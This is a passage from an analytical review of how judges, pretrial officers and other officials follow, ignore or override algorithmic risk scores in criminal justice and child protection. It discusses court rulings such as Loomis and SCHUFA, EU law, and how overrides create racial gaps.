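Angèle Christin, a communication scholar, compared criminal courts with web newsrooms, where software tracks how many people read each article. She observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York and gathered information on three courts in the United States and one in France, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). Managers in both fields often described their organizations as data-driven, but some reporters avoided the traffic figures, and many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk scores. Many court staff questioned the tools' reliability because for-profit companies had made some of them. One former prosecutor preferred to look at a defendant's actual behavior and called the data behind the scores "controversial".

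*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) draws on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. In both places, supporters of the software called it more objective than personal judgment. Police officers and legal professionals feared that it would devalue their experience and help managers watch them.

Officials resisted by foot-dragging, or putting off using the software, and by data obfuscation, or manipulating a system's data to make it useless. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) describes earlier research in which police officers interfered with patrol car antennas so that managers could not hear their conversations.

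Police officers were under more direct pressure to use the software, whereas court professionals could ignore it without consequences. Brayne and Christin attribute this difference to the stricter hierarchy in the police. They also argue that predictive software moves discretion to less visible parts of an organization. They studied only one police department and one court, so their findings don't establish how common these patterns are.

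In a 2019 national survey, by contrast, 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79 percent said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations (cited in Esthappan 2024, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*). If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16 percent reported regularly making decisions that matched the recommendations without regularly agreeing with the scores.

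### Pennsylvania: a recommendation that judges overlooked

Pennsylvania judges have ignored a risk score without organizing against it. A 2010 law required the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to adopt one, and the commission's *Risk Assessment* gives July 1, 2020, as the date it was introduced. The score is meant partly to help judges identify people who could receive an alternative sentence.

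The instrument gives each person 0 to 18 points based on age, gender, criminal record and current offense, to predict whether they will be convicted again within three years of release from prison. The judge sees neither the points nor a risk label. A small box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information" if the score is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a recommendation to seek more information, usually a pre-sentence report, in which probation staff describe the person's background.

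The recommendation can change a sentence only if the judge notices it on the form, orders a report they would not otherwise have ordered, and learns something useful from that report. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal judges in five counties, along with probation officers and commission staff, and found problems at every stage. Several judges asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One did not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Judges already had settled habits about when to order reports, and none wanted to change them. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, partly because in many counties they contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant.

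Only two judges regularly looked at the recommendation, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. Pruss approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to an interview were probably more familiar with risk tools than most, so use among other judges may be even lower. The commission's analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports. Which defendants got reports could have changed even though the rate did not, as happened with investigations in Allegheny County, but the judges described no such change.

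Public opposition helps explain why the box contains so little. From 2017 to 2019 the commission received more than 100 testimonies about the tool, overwhelmingly negative, and responded by removing the most controversial parts. An earlier version would have shown judges the risk score and how it compared with other people's. A community organizer who had opposed the tool called the final version "considerably less damaging". But the changes also removed information that some judges wanted. Over half of the judges said they would have preferred different information, such as how different sentences affect reoffending, how the commission had calculated the risk, or a label of low, moderate or high.

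Some judges objected on principle. About half worried that scores left out a defendant's humanity, and others mentioned racial bias or trusted their own experience more. One judge said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But these objections usually came up later in the interviews, when Pruss asked about concerns. Most judges said they followed the state's sentencing guidelines, and a slight majority supported using risk scores at some stage of a criminal case. Even among four strong advocates of risk tools, only one regularly consulted the state's tool. Habit and the lack of useful information therefore seem to explain why judges rarely used it better than principle does.

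Following the recommendation could sometimes have hurt the defendant. A pre-sentence report can take 60 days or more, and someone with a low score may face only a short sentence. One judge refused to keep a person in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

Pruss, who discloses taking part in activism against such technology, concludes that states should abandon risk scores because they cost a lot and have not been shown to help. The interviews support that conclusion for Pennsylvania's instrument, but because the form hides the score, they are weak evidence of what judges would do if they could see it.

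Four of the judges worked in Allegheny County, where child protection workers do pay attention to a different score. One likely reason for the difference is that a call screener needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss a high-risk report, while a judge can ignore the score without consequence.

### Bail judges who cite the score when it helps

At bail hearings, judges and lawyers can discuss the score openly. Esthappan, a sociologist who worked with the American Bar Foundation, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West. These were 44 percent of the judges assigned to bail hearings there. Esthappan also observed 50 hours of hearings in the Midwestern court.

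Many judges doubted the scores but still found them useful when they had little time. Hearings typically last about five minutes, and a judge may receive the file only as the case begins. One judge described going straight to the number when unprepared and using it to guess whether the prosecutor would ask for detention. Another judge, like child protection staff in Douglas County, found only very high or very low scores useful.

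Judges set the score aside when it conflicted with their own view of the case. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing about a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched Garcia interrupt a public defender who was arguing for release based on a client's low score. The case involved an extended magazine, which lets a gun hold more ammunition, and Garcia ordered detention because the charge outweighed the score.

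Judges also used scores to justify decisions to other people. One admitted sometimes citing the score to explain a bail decision that a victim opposed. In most of the hearings Esthappan observed, the judge began by saying that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. When judges went against a score, they often began their explanation with "despite".

Esthappan argues that judges cite scores selectively to justify harsh decisions, and that this makes biased decisions look objective and so reinforces inequality. The examples are more mixed, since Garcia was lenient with the 62-year-old and the judge who cited scores to victims was defending a decision more lenient than the victims wanted. Esthappan acknowledges that the study does not systematically measure how these practices affect release decisions.

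The argument about inequality is still plausible. If judges accept high scores more readily for Black defendants, as Green and Chen's online participants did, they can cite the score as an apparently neutral reason that a lawyer may find hard to challenge. To test this, researchers would need to compare what judges say about defendants of different races who have the same score. Esthappan suggests analyzing courtroom transcripts.

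### Scores as arguments for lawyers

Esthappan also interviewed 17 prosecutors and 18 public defenders, but used these interviews only as background, so there is less published evidence on lawyers. The public defender in Garcia's court used a low score to argue for release. In Riley's study, a public defender in Virginia said that a missing score counts against a client. If the file records that the defendant did not cooperate with the interview, the court may hold that against them, although refusing to talk to an official in jail is weak evidence of whether someone will return to court.

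Prosecutors may also pressure the staff who prepare the scores. Pretrial officers told Riley about uncomfortable conversations in which they felt prosecutors blamed them for the tool's recommendations, most often in cases of domestic violence or child sex offenses. One agency began printing a disclaimer on its reports that the recommendation came from the software and was not the staff's opinion.

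Defendants with lawyers can make the most use of a score as an argument. Judges in three of Esthappan's four courts described a shortage of public defenders that often left people unrepresented. Defendants without a lawyer may not know that a low score could help them, or that a high one rests on an old conviction. This could widen the gap between richer and poorer defendants even if the scores were equally accurate for both, but neither study measured this effect.

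### Officers who change the score before court

Riley focuses on pretrial officers, who prepare the score that the judge sees. Riley interviewed 74 people, 48 of them in Virginia, and observed work in eight jurisdictions. Virginia's pretrial tool is separate from the sentencing instruments that Stevenson and Doleac studied. An officer usually interviews the defendant in jail, fills in the risk factors, and receives a recommendation based on the risk level and the charge.

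Some of the answers used to calculate a score depend on the officer. One Virginia officer counted a defendant as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. A defendant who worked 25 hours could therefore get a different score depending on who conducted the interview, without either officer overriding it.

Officers also changed answers deliberately. When a defendant was close to the boundary between two recommendations, one officer would "play with" the answers on employment and drug abuse to see whether the result changed. It usually did not, but when it did, the officer sometimes kept the more favorable answer if it seemed legitimate.

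Officers can also override the recommendation openly, with a written reason, but state guidelines limit this to 15 percent of recommendations. One officer who overrode often said that the state had questioned the overrides and reviewed the officer's compliance rate "from time to time", but had not imposed any sanction. Riley found that officers could get around the limit by adding written comments for the court instead of recording an override.

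Suppose an officer reviews 100 recommendations and disagrees with 25, all of them for release. The officer overrides 15 and adds warnings to the other ten reports, and the judge detains all 25 people. The officer's recorded override rate is 15 percent, which meets the guideline. The other ten detentions look like the judge's own overrides, although the officer's warnings prompted them.

Some of the officers' reasons concerned harms that the tool doesn't predict. One officer was reluctant to release a homeless person who used heroin daily, fearing an overdose. Others feared blame. One recommended detention for people charged with rape, whatever the tool recommended, and explained, "let the judge override me". By contrast, several Virginia sentencing judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score protected them in rape cases. The officer's name is on the recommendation, which may make it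 harder to blame the software.

The records also omit some people. Pretrial officers suspected that jail staff sometimes falsely reported that defendants had declined an interview, to avoid arranging one. Those defendants never got a score, so no override rate includes them.

### What each behavior does to the records

The studies describe four behaviors that would affect override records differently. The table lists the pattern each would produce if it occurred alone.

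| Behavior | Where researchers found it | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the score | Pennsylvania sentencing | Decisions match the recommendation as often as they would if officials could not see it |
| Citing it selectively | Urban bail hearings | Judges mention the score mostly when it supports their decision |
| Adjusting the answers | Virginia pretrial agencies, Catalan prisons | Few overrides, and unusually many people just on the favored side of a cutoff |
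| Using it as cover | Urban bail hearings | Officials follow the score more often when they expect blame |

In Dane County, judges' decisions often matched recommendations they had not seen, so an adherence rate alone can't show whether judges look at the score.

Selective citing is even harder to detect from decisions alone. If judges decide first and mention the score afterward, introducing scores changes what they say in court but not whom they release. If they rely on the score only when rushed, they should follow it more often on busy days, which researchers could test using court schedules.

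When officials adjust the answers entered into a tool, they can make it look more influential than it is. Suppose a tool scores 200 defendants and recommends release for scores up to five. An officer changes the answers for 20 who scored six but seem safe, so that they score five. If the judge then follows every recommendation, the records show 100 percent adherence, although the officer rejected the tool's original result in 20 cases.

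The officer's changes would also distort a comparison of people on either side of the cutoff, because the 80 people left with six points are the ones the officer trusted less. Subtracting the jump at the cutoff from before a new recommendation, as Albright did in Kentucky, would remove the effect of adjustments officers had always made, but not of any that began with the recommendation. Researchers can look for adjustments by checking whether unusually many people score just below the cutoff.

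Officials can follow scores more often when they use them as protection from blame, as may have happened in Kentucky and among bail judges facing elections. But fear of blame can also increase overrides. The Virginia officer who feared being blamed if a released person committed rape went against recommendations to release. A high override rate for serious charges could therefore reflect the same fear that produces high adherence elsewhere.

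Agencies could keep every version of the answers so that auditors could count how often a change moved someone across a cutoff. Riley notes that closer oversight would reduce officers' autonomy, which can be useful in unusual cases. It might also encourage them to find less visible ways around the tool, as the police officers did with their antennas.

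## Court rulings and laws on relying on risk scores

US appeals courts have mostly allowed judges to use risk scores on the condition that the judge still decides, and European law gives people a right to a human decision. Both approaches assume that an official who can override a score will protect the person it describes. An appeals court has difficulty telling whether a score swayed a judge, because it usually has only one transcript and the judge's own account of the decision. To answer that question, researchers need a control group, cases on either side of a score cutoff, or months of courtroom observation.

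### The Loomis case

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offenses connected to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement let the judge consider the dismissed charges.

Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool also used in Broward County. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor still cited them as a reason for the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment. The judge then sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed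 by five years of supervision.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that using his risk score violated his right to due process (fair legal procedure). The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of his arguments.

Loomis first objected that the tool was secret. Its developer, Northpointe, treats the formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge knew how it weighted his answers. The court replied that Loomis could check the report's list of 21 questions and answers about his record. If the form listed 12 arrests and the true number was 10, he could correct it. But he could not find out whether the correction should change his score, or argue that the tool gave arrests too much weight.

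Loomis also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence. The justices agreed that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, and said that a sentence based mainly on it would raise due process problems. They saw no violation when a judge weighs the score with other facts and is free to disagree with it. Wisconsin's corrections department told its staff to expect to disagree with such tools in about 10 percent of cases, and the justices expected judges to use similar discretion.

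Loomis's last argument concerned gender. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used it because the formula was secret. The court reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both men and women. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on gender. Loomis did not claim a violation of equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified differences in treatment, so the court did not rule on that.

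### A score that may inform but not determine

The ruling bars judges from using a risk score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It also bars them from treating a score as the determining factor in whether a person can safely live in the community under supervision. Judges must explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

These limits are hard to reconcile with the same opinion, which also allows judges to use scores to divert low-risk people from prison. If two people are headed for prison and a judge diverts one because of a low score, the other goes to prison because they didn't have a low score. Virginia's judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation for leniency in much the same way.

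Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, a judge may consider COMPAS along with other factors but may not rely on it.

It is difficult to tell from a transcript which of the two a judge has done. The trial judge said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight, although the judge had named it at sentencing as a reason to rule out probation. Suppose a judge would have imposed five years without a score and imposes six after seeing one. The judge would cite the crime, the criminal record and the high score whether or not the score had changed the sentence, and might sincerely believe that it had not.

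### Why the warnings may not work

The court also required every sentencing report with a COMPAS score to carry written warnings:

- The developer has kept the scoring method secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority defendants as high risk.
- Nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
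- The tool was designed for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that these warnings are unlikely to change what judges do because they don't indicate how serious the problems are. If a Black defendant scores 8 out of 10, a judge who takes the third warning seriously still doesn't know whether to treat the score as a 7, a 5 or an 8. Judges also can't work this out themselves, because the method is secret and few judges have the training.

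The comment adds that legislatures and professional bodies encourage the use of these tools, and that people tend to anchor their judgment on a number even when they know it is weak. The law journal article *Algorithmic Injustice* also objects that the court offered only warning labels when it should have protected defendants' rights.

The court had trouble understanding the tool. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The majority had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, although, she wrote, "the court needed all the help it could get." She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case.

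The criticism of the warnings is persuasive, but it remains a prediction because none of the experiments described so far tested a written warning. Overreliance may also be less common than the critics fear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk-scoring tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Even if the average effect is modest, a judge's reliance on the score may still harm individual defendants, and the warnings are meant for those cases.

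### Where other courts drew the line

The Indiana Supreme Court had considered similar questions six years earlier in *Malenchik v. State*. It held that risk assessments "do not replace but may inform" a judge's sentencing decision. Judges may not treat a score as a reason for a longer or shorter sentence, but may use it to decide how the defendant serves the sentence. A judge might send a high-scoring defendant to a treatment program, for example, but should not add a year because of the score. Virginia's sex offender instrument, which raises the top of the recommended range for high scorers, would break this rule.

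The *Malenchik* rule also applies to defendants with low scores. In the companion case *J.S. v. State* (2010), summarized by the Indiana Office of Court Services, a man convicted of child molesting argued that the trial judge should have counted his relatively low score in his favor. The court applied the same rule.

In Iowa, three defendants challenged a tool called the Iowa Risk Revised. The judge rejected a plea agreement for one of them, Guise, and sentenced him to up to ten years in prison. According to the appeals court's opinion in *State v. Guise*, the judge explained the rejection by saying that Guise's risk level called for intensive supervision. This looks closer to a score deciding the outcome than anything in Loomis's transcript.

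An appeals court had sided with another defendant, Sean Gordon, because no statute or rule specifically authorized judges to use the tool, according to the Iowa Judicial Branch's *State of Iowa v. Sean David Gordon* (2018). But the Iowa Supreme Court did not decide whether using it violated due process, because it held that defendants could not raise that argument for the first time on appeal. It applied the same rule to Guise in *State v. Guise* (2018).

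A right that a lawyer must claim at the hearing is of little use to someone whose lawyer does not recognize the problem. In a later Iowa case, summarized by the Iowa Judicial Branch (2025), Ryan Allen made four arguments on appeal, but the court found he had preserved only one. He objected that the assessment counted his unemployment before prison although he now had a prison job. The court upheld the sentence.

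In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that withholding a defendant's full risk assessment violated due process because he could not challenge its accuracy. The judge had used the assessment to set the terms of John Walls's probation but let him see only a summary of the results. The ruling does not conflict with the one in Loomis's case, because Loomis already had the answers used to calculate his score and wanted the formula. Together, the two rulings suggest that defendants can insist on checking the facts behind a score but not the calculation.

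Canada's highest court considered whether the tools worked for the people they scored. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner serving two life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess him. Their results could affect a prisoner's security level, parole hearings and temporary leave (Matychuk, *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*). By seven votes to two, the court held that the service had breached its legal duty to take reasonable steps to keep its information accurate, because nobody had shown that the tools were accurate for Indigenous prisoners (Human Rights Law Centre, *Supreme Court of Canada rules use of psychological risk assessment tools*, 2018).

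*Ewert* requires the agency that uses a tool to check it. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018) explains that prison authorities must show that such tools work for Indigenous prisoners. In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's court knew that nobody had validated COMPAS on the state's population, and it required a warning to judges. The legal bases differed, as *Ewert* applied a statute about accurate information and *Loomis* a constitutional guarantee. But a duty to validate a tool protects people even if the official who reads the score never questions it.

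### Harris County: overrides without reasons

In these cases, defendants complained that officials had used a score or kept part of it from them. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, by contrast, officials regularly rejected recommendations to release people who had been arrested.

About 50,000 people a year were arrested in the county on misdemeanor charges alone. Pretrial staff interviewed those still in custody and scored them on 17 factors. Some factors concerned criminal history, but people also got a point for not owning a car, not having a landline or not having a full-time job. A 29-year-old man with no criminal record could score six points, enough to count as moderate risk, because he worked part-time, lived with a roommate, and had no car or landline. Staff usually recommended releasing people whose scores were high only for reasons like these.

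A hearing officer then set bail by video link, usually in one or two minutes, and the accused almost never had a lawyer. The officer could grant a personal bond, which lets someone go home without paying and owe the money only if they miss court. The table shows the results for 2015, taken from *ODonnell v. Harris County*, an April 2017 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas.

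| Staff recommendation | People | Personal bond denied |
|---|---|---|
| Release with standard supervision | 9,388 | 56.3% |
| Release with extra conditions | 4,816 | 84.8% |
| None | 11,935 | 96.9% |
| Detain | 4,716 | 97.1% |

Hearing officers followed roughly half of the recommendations overall, but they rejected 66.3 percent of those for release and only about 3 percent of those for detention.

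The hearing officers testified that they weighed each case individually, but Judge Lee Rosenthal did not find this credible. The county had a schedule that set a bail amount from the charge and the person's record, and the officers kept to that amount in about 89 percent of misdemeanor cases, or 81 percent according to the county's expert. They gave no written findings, though some forms had short notes such as "Safety". On its website, the pretrial agency answered a question about why hearing officers did not approve more personal bonds with "Good question!" The chief hearing officer did not keep track of how often she rejected a recommendation.

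When the officers overrode the risk assessment, they were usually following another table, and some were also following orders. In January 2018, a state commission publicly sanctioned hearing officers for "strictly following directives not to issue personal bonds", according to *ODonnell v. Harris County* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2018).

Rosenthal held that jailing people because they could not pay violated the Constitution. She required officials either to find that a person could pay or to explain why detention was necessary even though the person could not. She did not hold that officials must follow a risk assessment or explain every departure from it. The rejected recommendations still mattered as evidence, because the county's own staff had judged that many of these people could safely go home, and nobody had recorded why they were detained anyway. An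 agency that ignores recommendations without giving reasons creates a record that can be used against it.

In 2018 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, narrowed the requirements. It required the county to state reasons specific to each case but not to write 50,000 opinions a year, according to Midpage's *Maranda ODonnell v. Harris County*. The county settled in 2019 and agreed to release most people accused of misdemeanors without cash bail. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit overturned parts of its earlier decision, reasoning that federal courts should generally stay out of pending state criminal cases. In October 2026 Rosenthal refused to end the settlement because the state's attorney general and four local judges had waited too long to ask. KSAT's *Harris County’s cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld* (2026), republished from the Texas Tribune, includes an estimate from a lawyer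 who defended the settlement that the policy frees about 28,000 people a year. The settlement remains in force, but the 2018 ruling is no longer a secure basis for similar claims in other counties.

### The European right to a human decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when a law authorizes the decision and provides safeguards. Official guidance says that human involvement must be more than token, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

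The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it refused to give details, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score.

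This ruling makes adherence legally important. If a child protection agency in Europe dismissed nearly every low-scoring report, a parent or child might argue that the score was the decision, even if a caseworker signed the form. But high adherence does not prove strong reliance, since officials may agree with recommendations they have never seen, as Dane County's judges often did. To apply the SCHUFA test properly, a court would want to know what officials decide without the score, and few agencies could provide that information.

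The regulation does not cover police, prosecutors and criminal courts when they handle data for criminal justice purposes. A separate EU directive covers them and similarly bans solely automated decisions unless national law authorizes them with safeguards. The court in SCHUFA interpreted the regulation, so its reading does not automatically apply to a tool such as Catalonia's RisCanvi.

The EU's AI Act lists some uses of AI as high-risk, including certain tools that help law enforcement assess the risk of reoffending. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. Agencies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

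These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest, so the date is worth checking in the Act's amended text. The Act's ban on using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime has applied since February 2025. Simple checklists that staff add up by hand may fall outside the Act, because it covers only systems that meet its definition of AI.

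Article 14 of the EU AI Act warns against automation bias, or trusting a score too much, but not against trusting it too little, as Harris County's hearing officers did. It also requires that officials be able to override a score, but does not address whether their overrides are sound.

### Who has to give reasons

No general US rule requires officials to explain how they used a risk score. Garrett and Monahan point out that criminal justice lacks regulations found in other areas of law, such as rules on assessment criteria and standards for judges reviewing the results. Existing requirements apply to different decisions.

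| Rule | What officials must explain or record |
|---|---|
| Kentucky bail law of 2011 | Why they overrode a recommendation for release, in a few words |
| Virginia sentencing | Why a sentence is outside the guideline range, in writing; no reason for ignoring the risk score |
| US federal probation | Why they made a discretionary override, in writing, with a supervisor's approval |
| Wisconsin sentencing after *Loomis* | What supports the sentence apart from the score |
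| Harris County under the 2018 appeal ruling | Case-specific reasons for the bail decision |
| EU AI Act | The system's role in certain decisions, if the affected person asks; Article 14 requires no reasons for overrides |

Kentucky and the federal probation service ask for reasons when an official departs from a recommendation or label, which makes following it easier. Wisconsin asks judges to justify the sentence without the score, whether or not they agree with the score. That addresses the concern that judges will rely too much on scores, but a judge can always cite the crime and the criminal record, so the requirement may not change many sentences.

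Requiring written reasons also does not guarantee that an override helps the person being scored. Wisconsin's justices were reassured that staff were expected to disagree with the score in about 10 percent of cases. US federal probation officers, who must justify discretionary overrides in writing, overrode their own tool about as often, but nearly always to raise a person's risk label. These overrides made the labels less accurate.

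In other places the power to override did protect people. Dane County's judges ordered cash bail less often than the matrix recommended, and Allegheny's call screeners often gave little weight to scores that a software fault had made wrong. Allegheny's screeners and Harris County's hearing officers both had the legal power to depart from the recommendation, but they worked under different conditions. The screeners could read the family records behind the score. The hearing officers had a minute or two per hearing, no defense lawyer in the room and, in some cases, instructions from judges not to grant release.

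## What the cases share: how a fair score can produce unequal decisions

Allegheny's screeners narrowed a racial gap that their algorithm would have produced by itself, while Kentucky's judges widened one. The same arithmetic describes both results, using only the policy's recommendation and the official's decision in each case.

### Adding up the gap

Take a yes-or-no decision such as release. Within any group of defendants:

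people released = people the algorithm recommends releasing + people released against its advice − people detained against its advice

The last two terms together are the group's net overrides. Dividing by the size of the group turns the counts into rates, and subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives:

gap in the deployed system = algorithm's own gap + difference between the groups in net overrides

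This is true by definition, whatever the officials' reasons were.

Suppose a county has two groups of 1,000 defendants, and the algorithm recommends releasing 600 in each. Judges follow the release recommendation for 90 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B, and detain everyone else. They release 540 people in group A and 420 in group B. Net overrides lower the release rate by 6 percentage points in group A and 18 in group B, which creates a 12-point gap that the algorithm's recommendations did not have.

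The total number of overrides does not show whether the groups' release rates differ. If judges also released 30 people in group A and 150 in group B whom the algorithm recommended detaining, they would release 570 in each group, and the gap would vanish even though they had overridden 90 recommendations in group A and 330 in group B. Conversely, if judges overrode 100 recommendations in each group, all toward release in group A and all toward detention in group B, the gap would be 20 percentage points.

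In Kentucky, the gap between white and Black defendants in the rate of bail without money was 9.3 percentage points, of which 3.3 came from the recommendations and 6.0 from overrides. In Allegheny, overrides narrowed the racial gap. According to the revised figures from Stapleton and colleagues, workers investigated Black children at a rate 17.7 points lower than the algorithm alone would have, and white children at a rate 6.9 points lower. This reduced the gap in investigation rates from 17.9 points to 7.1. The racial gap in accuracy, judged by the outcomes that the tool predicts, was also smaller under the workers, at 5.8 points compared with 13.6 for the algorithm alone.

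The size of the override term depends on which rule is used to represent the algorithm's decisions. The 17.9 figure uses a cutoff of 15. If the rule were to investigate only the "mandatory" cases, the workers' overrides would account for a reduction of 4.6 points instead of 10.8.

The arithmetic also can't show whether the overrides were good decisions. US federal probation officers raised risk labels about twice as often for white people as for Black people, which shifted the racial gap in labels against white people and made the labels less accurate. An override also isn't necessarily a response to the score, since a judge who never looks at a recommendation will still depart from it in some cases.

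### Three ways to get the same 12 points

In the invented county, judges followed the recommendation for 90 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other. One possible reason is that each judge detains people from group B whom the same judge would release if they belonged to group A.

Each judge could also treat both groups alike while serving a different population. If one judge follows every release recommendation and hears three-quarters of group A's cases and a quarter of group B's, and another follows 60 percent and hears the rest, together they follow 90 percent of release recommendations for group A and 70 percent for group B.

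Or the judges could be acting on facts that the score lacks. Suppose every judge detains anyone whose police report mentions a threat to a witness. If the reports mention a threat for 10 percent of the people in group A whom the algorithm would release, and for 30 percent of those in group B, the judges again release 90 percent and 70 percent of them.

Researchers can separate the first two by comparing people who appeared before the same official. In Kentucky, this removed about three-quarters of the racial difference in the effect of the recommendation, which suggests that much of the difference arose between judges who served different populations. Albright cites research by Feigenberg and Miller that found a similar pattern in the US South, where racially mixed jurisdictions punish similar cases more severely than racially uniform ones. The recommendation would have evened out such differences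 if every judge had followed it, but it added to them because judges followed it mainly in the whiter counties.

Officials can differ in how closely they follow a score without creating a racial gap. Allegheny's junior screeners followed the score more closely than senior ones, but Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that the effect of experience on decisions differed by the child's race. The screeners also work in one central office, so they are less likely than Kentucky's judges to see very different populations.

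In Virginia, most of the gap at equal scores remained among defendants sentenced by the same judge. The remaining possible explanations are unequal treatment and facts missing from the records, such as the terms of plea deals.

Facts outside the score may explain more in child protection, though studies of Allegheny County disagree about how much. Cheng and Chouldechova found that the gap at equal scores nearly disappeared once they accounted for the allegations and similar details. Rittenhouse and colleagues also controlled for the allegations but still found a gap of 6.4 points before the tool was introduced and about half that afterward. One Allegheny worker told Cheng and colleagues that a person's prison term ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today." Staff in Douglas County, Colorado, also faulted the score for lacking context, though Eiermann and colleagues did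 not find that they resisted algorithms on principle.

But facts outside the score can also be biased. If police are quicker to write down a threat when the suspect belongs to group B, a judge who relies on the report passes that bias on, and an analysis that controls for the report will not detect it. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing children in equal danger, regardless of what their files contained. Before the tool was introduced, screeners were roughly 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment. Afterward, the difference was about 6 to 7 points. These are ranges because the county did not assign reports to screeners at random. The study measures danger by placement in foster care, so any bias in those placements also affects the results.

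The remedy depends on the cause. Training judges to treat similar cases the same way would do little in a state where most already do, and a stricter default would prevent useful overrides as well as biased ones.

### Why a score that ignores race can leave a gap untouched

Most designers leave race out of risk scores, hoping to make decisions fairer. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, show mathematically that this can fail when a person makes the final decision. In their model, an official starts out overestimating the difference between two groups and adjusts that belief after seeing the score.

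Suppose two people, one from group A and one from group B, have the same record. The official thinks the person from group A has a 26 percent chance of missing court and the person from group B a 38 percent chance. The true figures are 22 and 26 percent. A score that ignores group membership is the average, 24 percent, for both. The official gives the score three-quarters of the weight and the prior belief one-quarter.

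| Who estimates the risk | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official alone | 26% | 38% | 12 |
| Score that ignores group, alone | 24% | 24% | 0 |
| Official with that score | 20% | 32% | 12 |
| Score that uses group, alone | 22% | 26% | 4 |
| Official with that score | 23% | 29% | 6 |

The score that ignores group tells the official that people with this record are safer than expected, so both estimates fall by six points. It contains no information about the difference between the groups, and the official's mistaken belief about that difference survives intact. The score that uses group membership corrects each estimate separately:

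official's gap = (1 − w) × believed gap + w × true gap

Here w is the weight on the score, and it grows with the amount of data behind the score. With the score that ignores group, the gap stays at 12 however much data the county collects.

The score that ignores group looks fairer on its own. But when this official uses it, the gap is twice as large as with the other score, and the estimates are less accurate for both groups. An audit of the scores alone would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

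The argument holds only if the official overestimates the difference. If the official underestimates it, the result reverses, and a score that uses group membership widens the gap. An official who refuses to revise the belief learns nothing from either score.

The model also assumes that the official already knows every fact behind the score. If a caseworker has no time to read a family's history and uses race as a rough guide to it, a score that ignores race can supply the history and narrow the gap. *Better Together?* gives this kind of explanation for the narrower gap among low-scoring Black children in the Colorado trial. So the model applies better to a judge who has read the file than to a rushed one.

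Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,241 online participants guessed how well people had done on a short math test. Participants saw each person's gender, age and education, along with the average result of similar people. Some saw averages that pooled men and women, while others saw separate averages for each. Women had done better than men, but participants who saw pooled averages guessed that women had done worse. Among those who saw separate averages, the difference between guesses for women and men was too small to distinguish from zero.

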